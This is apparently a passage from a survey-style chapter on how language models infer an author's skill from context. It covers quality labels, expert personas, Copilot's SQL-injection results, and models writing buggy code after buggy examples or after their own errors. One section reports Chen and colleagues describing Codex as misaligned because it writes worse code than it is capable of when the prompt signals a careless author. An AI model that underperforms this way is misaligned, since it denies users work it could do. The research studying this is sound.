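A model can come to depend on its labels. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score fell to 50.3, more than five points below the ordinary model, and its CommonsenseQA score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. Using plain text for the last 10% of training prevented this. Mixing in the same share of plain text from the beginning worked nearly as well, with a score of 56.4. Korbak and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving the markers off 1% of sentences, which slightly improved their models' general ability.

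*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained with and without labels on artificial text. The text is generated from formal grammars, so the researchers know the hidden source of every text and can control how much the labels reveal about it. The models trained with labels were worse at working out the source from the text alone when the prompt was short, but about as good when it was long.

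A likely reason is that a model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring a text's source, because the label reveals much of what an ordinary model has to infer from the opening words. The main tests by Gao and colleagues used prompts with five worked examples, which would hide this weakness.

The finding matters for anyone who trains a model with quality labels but expects users to write short, unlabelled prompts. Most users have no quality label to supply, so the model has to infer the appropriate standard of work from the wording of the prompt.

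## Prompts that imply a skilled author

A user with no quality label to supply can still prompt with words that usually accompany good work, such as a respected programmer's name or a statement that an expert is answering. Such wording mattered a lot with early language models, which only continued text. After a bare question, they might produce a good answer, a bad answer or more questions. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors" because its probabilities cover all the ways any person might continue the prompt. They advised users to write prompts that fit the continuation they want and conflict with those they don't.

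A prompt that implies a skilled author can raise a model's score by making a less able author unlikely, or by making the wrong kind of document unlikely, such as a quiz with no answers. A better score after adding "by an expert" therefore does not show that the model inferred greater skill, unless it also beats the score from a prompt that makes the format equally clear without mentioning an expert.

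### A programmer's name at the top of the file

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, studied the security of code from GitHub Copilot, at the time a tool for completing code in a text editor. Its model was trained on general text and then on public code from GitHub. In one part of the study, they tested 17 versions of a single unfinished program. Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. If such a function pastes the user's text straight into a database command, an attacker can enter their own commands, a weakness known as SQL injection.

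Copilot offered up to 25 usable programs for each version, and an automated tool checked them for the weakness. The table shows the versions most relevant to the author's skill, along with two trivial changes for comparison.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% |
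| Comment "NOTE: fixed" | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Comment "NOTE: fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| "in a secure manner" added to the task | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| "delete" instead of "remove" | 9 of 25 | 36% |

Petrov is the lead author of urllib3, a very popular Python library. Pearce and colleagues reasoned that many people must have checked his code for security errors, so his name should go with good practice. The results point in the direction they expected, but the numbers are very small. With Petrov's name, there were two fewer vulnerable programs out of 25. With the name of Pearce, the paper's own lead author, the vulnerable share nearly doubled, but a gap that large between two independent samples of this size would occur about one time in seven even if the name made no difference.

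The unaltered prompt may also have produced fewer vulnerable programs than usual by chance. Twelve of the 16 changes raised the number of vulnerable programs, including the switch to tabs, and the average across all versions was 37%. Compared with that average, Pearce's name made little difference and Petrov's looks more helpful. One name of each kind and one task are too few to separate an author's reputation from other differences between the names, such as how often they occur in public code. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) later repeated part of the study with a newer version of Copilot in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, but they covered only the tests of different weaknesses and did not vary the author.

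All three phrases about repair or security were followed by more vulnerable programs, the opposite of the intended effect, although the samples are again small. Pearce and colleagues had assumed that "NOTE: fixed" would be associated with functions that someone had repaired. But programmers also write such notes in files with a history of bugs, and "sql injection vulnerability" often appears beside examples of vulnerable code. To a model that continues documents, these words may therefore be evidence of a worse file, but this is only a guess.

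A sample of the author's work had a much clearer effect than any description. When the file already contained a secure database function, none of the 18 programs that Copilot wrote had the weakness.

### A correct solution and a masterful translator

A header can also state that the work is correct without naming anyone. *StarCoder* (2023) reports a test of this on the open code model of the same name, which has 15.5 billion parameters. On the HumanEval programming problems, the model sometimes wrote no solution and filled in the function with Python's "pass" statement, which does nothing, or with a comment such as "Insert code here". StarCoder's developers tried a few openings to prevent this. The best gave the file a name, "solutions/solution_1.py", followed by the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". It raised pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single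 answer, from 33.6% to 40.8%, or about 12 more of the 164 problems.

The empty answers suggest that the file name and comment in the header helped by indicating that the file contains solutions. Public code includes many exercises in which a teacher describes a function and leaves the body blank for students. A HumanEval problem looks much like one of these, so a blank body is an accurate prediction rather than a sign of poor programming. The word "correct" could also have made a careful author more likely, but that is a less simple explanation. The developers give only the overall scores, so it isn't clear how many of the extra solutions replaced blank ones. They also chose the header using the same problems on which they report the gain, which tends to exaggerate it.

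The header did not work on other models. It had a negligible effect on StarCoderBase, which the developers trained further on Python to make StarCoder, so a phrase that helps one model may do nothing for a very similar one. On CodeGen, a model from another developer, they could use only the comment, which mentions correctness, because CodeGen has no special place for a file name. The comment lowered CodeGen's score to 28.1%.

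Reynolds and McDonell's best-known prompt explicitly mentions a skilled translator. After giving a French sentence, it continues: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They compared it with the format from the original GPT-3 paper and with a plain layout that has only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches a human translation, for two versions of GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell reran the original format themselves to get its scores.

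| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colons, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Compared with the original format without examples, the masterful translator prompt scored 10.6 points higher on the smaller model, Babbage, and 14.2 higher on Curie. The plain colon prompt, which doesn't mention skill, scored 7.6 and 14.6 points higher. Format therefore explains the whole gain on Curie and most of it on Babbage. The remaining three points on Babbage might come from the translator's implied skill, or from putting the task in a full sentence. Reynolds and McDonell did not test a prompt describing an ordinary translator, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

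*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) cites the translator prompt as an example of role-play, in which a format indicating an expert's answer did better than a few worked examples. The translator prompt did do better than the original format with ten examples, but on Curie it did not do better than the plain colons with ten examples. Reynolds and McDonell put more weight on making the task clear. They found that adding one worked example to the plain colons lowered the scores by more than five points on both models, because GPT-3 sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of the same story.

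These experiments provide little firm evidence that a few words about skill made completion models more skilful. The strongest evidence comes from the "Professor Smith" prompt, but that prompt also contained sample answers.

### Expert personas on questions with known answers

Post-trained assistants don't need a prompt to signal that a question calls for an answer, so format should matter less for them. Users kept the habit anyway, and "You are an expert in..." became standard advice for prompting ChatGPT. An instruction to answer as a described person is called a persona prompt.

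Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, provided early evidence that such prompts worked. They gave Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Each prompt asked the model which answer it would choose "if you were" an expert in the question's subject, a related subject or an unrelated one. The model did better as an expert in the question's subject than as an expert in another subject.

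In a second test, the model described types of birds and cars, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. Descriptions from a "bird expert" worked better for birds than those from a "car expert". The model also described cars better as a man than as a woman. The persona seems to make the model draw on whatever the training text associates with such a person, including expertise and stereotypes.

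The comparison between experts lacks the most useful baseline, a prompt with no persona. Without it, a chemistry expert could beat a law expert on chemistry questions either because the right persona raised the score or because the wrong one lowered it. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, list the work of Salewski and colleagues among several studies that lacked this baseline.

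Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, included that baseline a year earlier. They assigned 162 personas to seven post-trained models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, by putting the instruction "You are a..." before each question. They also tried 30 versions of "helpful assistant" to measure how much the scores change with wording alone. Most personas described traits such as nationality, religion or profession, but some professions matched subjects in MMLU. The table ranks these by average accuracy across the models, with 1 as the best.

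| Personas | Rank on their own subject | Rank of no persona on that subject | Rank on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 2 | 75 |
| Technology | 22.7 | 22 | 60.3 |
| Psychologist | 1 | 3 | 56 |
| Health | 58.6 | 1 | 90.6 |

The models ranked first on MMLU as a whole when given no persona. Averaged by group, only the psychologist personas beat this baseline on their own subject. The best single persona also beat it in law and computer science, but using it would have required knowing in advance which persona to choose. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, which may be small near the top.

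The pattern across subjects looks like the imitation of a specialist. Law personas ranked near the top on law questions but 75th on average across all subjects. This agrees with Salewski and colleagues' finding and suggests that much of what they found came from experts doing worse outside their fields.

### What nine models gained and lost

Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed this up in *Principled Personas*, testing nine post-trained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic puzzles, all with known answers. Some personas named the general field of the task, such as "an expert in biology". For others, a separate model read each question and wrote an expert persona to fit it, whose expertise could be broad ("history"), focused ("ancient history")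 or very narrow ("Minoan civilization").

Scores improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. It showed no significant loss on any task with the experts written for each question, and it improved on 37% of tasks with the focused experts. But Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks with the narrow experts, twice as many as it improved on. Averaged over models and tasks, only the experts written for each question brought a significant gain, while the gain from naming the general field was too small to distinguish from zero.

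Those personas may help by hinting at the relevant concept rather than by implying skill. One of them specialised in "properties of the ceiling function", which is the concept needed to answer the question. Testing the hint without a persona, using an instruction such as "This question is about the ceiling function", would show how much of the gain comes from the hint, but the study did not do this.

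The gains are modest. Each step in specialization, from broad to focused to narrow expert, added 0.8 percentage points on average. Each step up in the persona's education added 0.7 points, and each step from an unrelated field towards the right one added 0.2.

Irrelevant details could have much larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, such as "Your favorite color is green". In the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. When they judged each model by its worst name or colour on each task, the effect was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks and was usually a loss of accuracy. Picking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the typical effect, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust.

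A favourite colour gives no reason to expect poor mathematics, so inferred skill is an unlikely cause. Answer format could be part of the cause, because the researchers extracted answers with fixed patterns, which might miss a correct answer if the model starts chatting in character. Whatever the cause, a change of a point or two under an expert persona is hard to attribute to expertise when a persona's favourite colour can change the score by more.

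### Better presentation with lower accuracy

The results so far concern questions with a single right answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, compared such questions with open-ended ones. They tested six models with short, medium and long expert descriptions generated by another prompt. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. If the description worked by implying skill, more detail about the expert's abilities should have raised accuracy, or at least not lowered it.

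The open-ended questions came from MT-Bench, where a language model scores each answer out of 10. Expert personas matched to each question's category changed the average scores as follows.

| Category | Change with a matched expert |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

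Writing and role-play also improved. In one example, an email to a supervisor scored 7 without a persona and 9 with a writing-expert persona, and the higher-scoring version had a subject line and a numbered list of points. But in a math example, the model calculated a dice probability correctly without a persona and got it wrong with a mathematics-expert persona, which lowered the score from 9 to 1.5.

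Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what models learn in post-training, such as tone and layout, but interfere with knowledge and reasoning from pretraining. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that competes with recalling facts. The MMLU result supports the claim about interference, but the MT-Bench categories fit it only loosely. Science questions also require facts, and reasoning improved while mathematics got slightly worse. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a single answer like the one about dice can move a category's average by several tenths of a point.

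This result seems to conflict with *Principled Personas*, where expert personas seldom did harm, but the prompts differed considerably. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one short sentence, while the longest descriptions in the later study were much more detailed and did the most harm. In both studies, a persona rarely made factual answers much more accurate.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, looked more closely at how open-ended answers change. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it. The table shows three of the qualities and the average of all six. In the last row, a retrieval system chose the specialist from a list of 38.

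| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Chosen specialist | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The specialist's answers were longer, with more caveats and technical terms. They seemed more expert but less clear, and these two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Xiao and colleagues had written the role descriptions to encourage professional terminology, so part of the added depth is what they asked for. A model judged the accuracy of the answers without checking them against known answers, but its scores show no sign that the specialist knew more.

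Whether the change helped depended on the type of question. Specialist personas scored slightly higher than the baseline when people wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower when people wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation (4.32 against 4.44). A persona could therefore be useful to someone who wants a doctor's caution and thoroughness, even if it adds nothing to the model's medical knowledge.

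### Whether post-training has already chosen the expert

The gains may be small because post-training has already made the default character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, a competent author. Calling this character an expert would then add little information.

In the invented example of the two kinds of programmer, the experts' header lowered the error rate from 22.5% to 8.5%. Suppose post-training has already raised the probability of an expert to 99%. The error rate is then 5.35% without the header and 5.04% with it, so the header removes 0.3 points of error instead of 14, even though it is equally strong evidence of an expert in both cases. An equally strong sign of a novice would have a larger effect, raising the rate from 5.35% to 7.9%.

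Several findings fit this picture. The models in Luz de Araujo and Roth's study scored best on MMLU with no persona, and narrower specialist personas did worse outside their fields, as they would if the default character were already a well-informed generalist. Hu and colleagues found gains in tone and layout, where there is no single best default and a description of the author gives the model new information. The gap in average score between the best and worst of the 162 personas was also much smaller for GPT-4 (4.6 points) than for GPT-3.5 (20.8 points). A firmer default character could explain that, but so could many other differences between the two models.

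The losses are harder to explain this way. A redundant cue should have no effect, yet detailed expert descriptions lowered MMLU accuracy by several points, and a name or a colour sometimes lowered it much more. Hu and colleagues also found larger MMLU losses in models that developers had trained more heavily to follow system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Post-training reinforced good answers given in a default character, and a persona may move such models away from that character. If so, any persona lowers accuracy somewhat, and an expert persona has to offset that loss before it can bring any gain.

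Results from two reasoning models also suggest that the described person may matter less than the added text. Both models were trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Every persona raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert matched to the question did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt encouraged the models to reason more. These two models date from early 2025, and most of the others in the persona studies are older, so today's strongest assistants could behave differently.

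A simpler explanation for the missing gains is that the models may lack the knowledge to answer the remaining questions, in which case no description of the author would help, with or without post-training. Giving the same expert personas to a base model and its post-trained version would help distinguish the two explanations. The base model should gain much more if post-training already provides the benefit of these prompts, while neither should gain much if the knowledge is missing.

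No published experiment appears to have done this. When Hu and colleagues report gains over a "base model", they mean the post-trained model without a persona. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models without personas, and on one set of medical problems the base models did better in most categories. So post-training does not always improve a model's effective competence, and the default character may leave more room for improvement on some tasks than the explanation assumes.

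*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) compares personas in base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, but it measures how strongly a character seeks wealth, and it produces the character by removing parts of the network instead of changing the prompt. With the most effective method, the effect was somewhat stronger in the post-trained version (70.5%) than in the base version (66.0%). This suggests that post-training leaves other characters available, at least when they differ in values.

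Indirect evidence from base models is mixed. The professor prompt made answers much more truthful, but the solution header had no effect on StarCoderBase, and invented web addresses barely helped Gao and colleagues' ordinary model. A fair comparison of base and post-trained versions would also need to make the format equally clear to both. Otherwise an expert persona might help the base model only by indicating that an answer should follow, whereas the post-trained version answers by default.

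## Faulty context and faulty output

Code already in a file is more direct evidence of its author's skill than a name or a comment at the top. In the study by Pearce and colleagues, Copilot wrote no vulnerable programs when the file already contained a secure function. But unfinished software usually contains bugs that nobody has noticed yet. If a bug suggests a careless author, a model that continues the file can be expected to add more bugs, even when it could write correct code.

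### The Codex experiment

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They used Codex, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained further on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub. The largest model they tested had 12 billion parameters and solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 13.2% for a model with 300 million.

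The researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. Most prompts contained three of these problems, chosen at random, with their solutions as examples, followed by the description of a new problem. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Some prompts also had a comment instructing the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs", and some had no examples. The researchers scored only the new solution.

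The bugs were ones that programmers easily overlook. One function should alphabetize the letters of each word in a sentence, but one wrong variable name makes it sort the whole sentence once for every word. Another should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the user names the one farther from the Sun first.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and this gap widened with model size. The comment helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no solved problems in the prompt, Codex did worse than it could. The buggy and correct prompts had the same layout and almost the same text, so format cannot explain the difference in results, though it might explain the effect of the StarCoder header.

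### Whether Codex could have done better

Chen and colleagues looked for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable, and they describe this one as misalignment. They concede that it's unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions, but they think it is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user. They expect it to continue confused code with more confused code, however capable it is.

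To make this measurable, they call a model misaligned if it gives one answer when the user would prefer another, despite being capable of giving the preferred answer and of telling which answer the user wants. Capability here includes anything that prompting, a small amount of fine-tuning or a change to the model's internals could bring out.

Codex met one of the two conditions in at least one setting: it wrote fewer bugs after correct examples, so it was capable of better code. The researchers did not test the other condition, whether it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction to write correct code. The instruction may also be evidence of a bad file, like the security notes in the Copilot study, because it mentions bugs in the previous code.

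They also consider the objection that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that Codex could not write good code after them, which would make the result a lack of robustness instead of misalignment. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bug, such as counting one step too few. This is a reasonable answer for each individual bug, but a file with three carefully documented problems, each followed by a wrong solution, is probably much rarer than any of its bugs. Adding a set of prompts with odd but correct solutions would have shown how much harm comes from oddness alone.

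### Four explanations and their predictions

A model may write bad code after bad code for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply at the same time.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model imitates a careless author | New mistakes in tasks that don't depend on the old ones |
| Unusual input confuses the model | Similar harm from code that is odd but correct, and less harm from common bugs |
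| The existing code makes a correct continuation hard | Harm only where the new code depends on the fault, and none once somebody repairs it |
| The model recalls known bugs | Exact copies of published bugs, even after clean code, and few copies of bugs it never saw |

Faulty output is an implied-author effect only when the model is imitating a careless author. In that case, a signal of higher quality could correct the model's wrong estimate of the author. The signal would not fix a function whose third line is already wrong if the model can only add to it.

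The Codex experiment rules out two of the explanations. The new function didn't use the earlier ones, so their bugs could not make it harder to write. Recall can't explain the gap either, because the researchers wrote the new problems by hand and gave the model the same ones after both kinds of example. Of the two remaining explanations, imitation seems more likely than confusion because the bugs were so ordinary, but the experiment doesn't rule out some confusion.

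A chess experiment suggests a way to separate them. Karvonen's model played badly after 20 random moves and recovered part of its strength when he added a skill vector to its activations. If a similar vector, computed from good and bad code, restored a code model's performance after buggy examples, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had lowered its estimate of the author's skill.

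### Finishing a function that already has a bug

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied a more everyday case, in which the bug is in the function the model has to finish. For their buggy-HumanEval dataset, they took correct solutions and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as + with − or < with ≥, keeping only the changes that made the solution fail its tests. They then cut the solutions off somewhere after the changed operator, leaving 1,896 unfinished functions from 107 problems, and asked a model to finish each one.

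The table gives pass@1 for each model. In the middle column, the model received the problem description but none of the existing solution.

| Model | Correct beginning | No beginning | One reversed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 68.9% | 20.2% | 4.4% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
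| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

One wrong operator removed nearly all of the models' success, and every model did worse than if it had received no code. The tests judged the whole function, including the faulty line, which the models could not change, so the function would fail even if a model ignored the bug and wrote an expert's ending. That may explain why the effect looks much larger than the Codex experiment would suggest.

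When CodeGen models completed code that began with a bug, most of the drop in pass rate came from the bug itself rather than from worse endings. Dinh and colleagues compared CodeGen 2B's most common ending after the buggy beginning with its most common ending after the correct one, and the two were identical in 90% of cases. The researchers also attached the endings written after buggy beginnings to the correct beginnings. This raised the pass rate from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for endings written after correct code. For the smallest CodeGen model, it rose from 0.7% to 31.6%, compared with 43.0%. In both cases, repairing the beginning recovered about 73% of the loss.

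The other 27% may include good repairs as well as carelessness, because some endings work only with the bug. In one problem, the function should compare every pair of different numbers in a list, but the reversed operator made it select each number's comparison with itself. The model added an instruction to skip those cases, which produced a correct program. With the original beginning, the same ending would skip all the comparisons that matter, so good repairs of this kind count as failures after the swap.

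The models did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line they received, where they still had a chance to work around it. These results are consistent with the buggy beginning being hard to complete correctly, and they give little support to the idea that one bug made the model imitate a worse programmer. They are also evidence against the idea that the bug confused the model, because a confused model would not usually write the same ending as before.

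The second dataset, buggy-FixEval, is less clear. It contains 292 pairs of half-finished programs from programming contests, one from a rejected attempt and the other from the same person's accepted solution. In one rejected attempt, the contestant had to check whether a word ended with the letter s but left out the quotation marks, so the program compared the last letter with the variable s, which held the whole word. CodeGen 2B's pass rate was 37.8% when it completed the accepted halves and 4.3% when it completed the rejected ones. Here, attaching the endings it wrote for the rejected halves to the accepted halves raised the 4.3% only to 4.6%.

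With real mistakes, most of what the model wrote was unusable even after the repair. The model could have been imitating a careless author, which buggy-HumanEval failed to show. However, the buggy and repaired halves can differ in several places, and Dinh and colleagues note that some of the differences are not bug fixes. An ending that fits one half may therefore fail with the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a renamed variable. They take the results of the swap as evidence that models fail to react to bugs, but this conclusion fits only the artificial bugs.

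Dinh and colleagues could often locate the bug from the model's own token probabilities. They looked for the token whose probability fell furthest below that of the model's preferred token, which identified the faulty line in about 82% of cases on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval. When another model rewrote the suspected line before CodeGen 2B completed the program, CodeGen 2B's pass rate on buggy-HumanEval rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. On correct beginnings, the same step lowered its pass rate from 54.9% to 49.6%, because the other model sometimes rewrote good code.

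The gap in the Codex experiment might widen with model size because larger models infer the author more accurately, but one would expect it to widen even without any such inference, because better models have more correct answers to lose. Between the smallest and largest CodeGen models, the loss from one reversed operator grew from 42 to 65 percentage points, although the main cause was a line that the model couldn't change. If buggy examples had eliminated a quarter of every Codex model's successes, the loss would have been about 3 points for the model with 300 million parameters and 7 for the one with 12 billion.

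### Lines that programmers once got wrong

A model may also produce a bug when nothing in its context is wrong. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code before the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the next line it wrote with both the historical bug and its later correction. For comparison, they also had the models complete 546 other lines of the same types, mostly from the same files.

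GPT-4 reproduced the corrected line exactly in 12.27% of the bug-prone cases, compared with 29.85% for the ordinary lines, so the bug-prone lines were harder to predict. These figures understate how often its code would work, because an equivalent line written differently does not count as a match.

The implied author probably did not cause this difference. Most of the ordinary lines came from the same files as the bugs, so the evidence about who was writing was much the same for both. People had already made mistakes on the buggy lines and not on the ordinary ones, which is a good reason to expect the buggy lines to be harder.

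More strikingly, the models often made the same mistake as the original programmer. Guo and colleagues classed an answer as buggy if its wording was closer to the old bug than to the correction. They report that, on average, 44.44% of the buggy answers were exact copies of the historical bug. That average may be somewhat too high, since the seven figures in their results average 36.7% and pooling all the buggy answers gives 39.8%. The rate varied widely between models, from 15% for Gemma-7B to almost 83% for GPT-4o.

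Exact copies suggest that a model has memorised the code, but they don't prove it, because a programmer's mistake is often the most natural thing to write at that point. In one example, the code should have taken its second value from an object called p2 but took it from p1, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. A model that had never seen the file might make it too.

A better test uses newer bugs, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023.

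| Model and source of the bugs | Matches the correction | Matches the bug | Exact copies, as a share of buggy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 27.7% | 27.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o, ConDefects | 11.2% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-7B, Defects4J | 6.2% | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-7B, ConDefects | 7.6% | 5.9% | 19.4% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that the pattern stayed similar on newer code, where GPT-4o still gave about as many buggy answers as correct ones. But GPT-4o's exact copies of both bugs and corrections fell sharply, while Gemma-7B's rose slightly. This would be expected if GPT-4o had memorised much of Defects4J, including both versions of many lines, and Gemma-7B had not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two collections may differ in other ways, but it makes recall a likely explanation for many of GPT-4o's copied bugs. About a fifth of the buggy answers on newer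 code were still exact copies, probably because the mistakes were natural ones to make.

DeepSeek-R1 still had difficulty despite reasoning at length. It matched the correction in 13.9% of the bug-prone cases and the ordinary line in 29.9%, almost the same as GPT-4. It reproduced the historical bug in 11.9% of cases.

### A model's own mistakes

On a long task, much of a model's context is its own earlier output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether a model that has made mistakes goes on to make more of them, an effect they call self-conditioning.

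The task requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn.

If accuracy stayed constant at *p* per step, the probability of completing *t* steps without a mistake would be *p*ᵗ. The number of steps at which this probability falls to *s* is then

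H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy on each step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below an even chance within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so a small constant error rate doesn't explain the result.

A longer context might cause this decline by itself. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with an entirely correct history must come from the length of the context, and any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

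Accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length. But they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that size does not reduce self-conditioning, and at one point say the effect increases with size. As with the code models, this may partly be because the larger models had more accuracy to lose.

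The scoring makes this better evidence of an implied-author effect than the low pass rates on buggy-HumanEval. An answer counts as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total is wrong. A planted error doesn't make the next turn harder, and there is no published bug to recall. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model is predicting the most likely continuation of its context, and they compare the decline to a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". Confusion could still explain the decline, since a long series of sums with random mistakes is an unusual document. The model might also infer that the task isn't exact addition.

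### When reasoning removes the effect

Self-conditioning disappeared in the thinking versions of Qwen3, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever is in the context. Alternatively, earlier turns may not influence the model because its previous reasoning is no longer in the context and it works on each turn from scratch. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

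Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, even when the researchers filled the history with matching steps. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it, but deleting earlier turns from the context reduced it. So reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. A model may need to have learned to reason independently of its past answers, or it may only need to have them removed from its context. The thinking result comes from one family of models on one artificial task, although Sinha and colleagues also report that self-conditioning is a significant cause of agent failures on three more realistic benchmarks, including household tasks and online shopping.

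### Carrying an error forward

A planted mistake can persist without making a model less competent. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 a 400-step task with its thinking mode turned off. At each step the model had to process a short record, add two numbers, increment a counter and recognise any record it had already seen. He scored these parts separately, which Sinha and colleagues had not done within a single run.

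Without intervention, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one counter value in its history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value, and its count was still 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. When he put a reminder of the correct value before each new record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

The model still added one correctly at every step, and the instructions had told it to carry the value forward. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have counted those steps as correct, although the result looks like a serious failure if the counter is compared with the true number of records. In the unchanged endings in buggy-HumanEval, the model similarly did its own part well and left the old mistake in place.

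In the same work, context that contained no mistakes also did harm. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter eventually went wrong in all 20 runs. In a follow-up over 200 steps, it went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone and in none when each block came with a reminder of the correct value. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count and four stayed correct to the end.

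A decline over a long run is not by itself evidence of self-conditioning, because not every late error comes from earlier ones. The model sometimes failed to recognise a repeated record or wrongly reported a new one as a repeat, and the rate of these errors rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one of his two machines. Five errors are too few to measure the increase well. The second half was also harder, because only that half required the model to recognise records from 300 steps earlier.

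### Coding agents in badly written codebases

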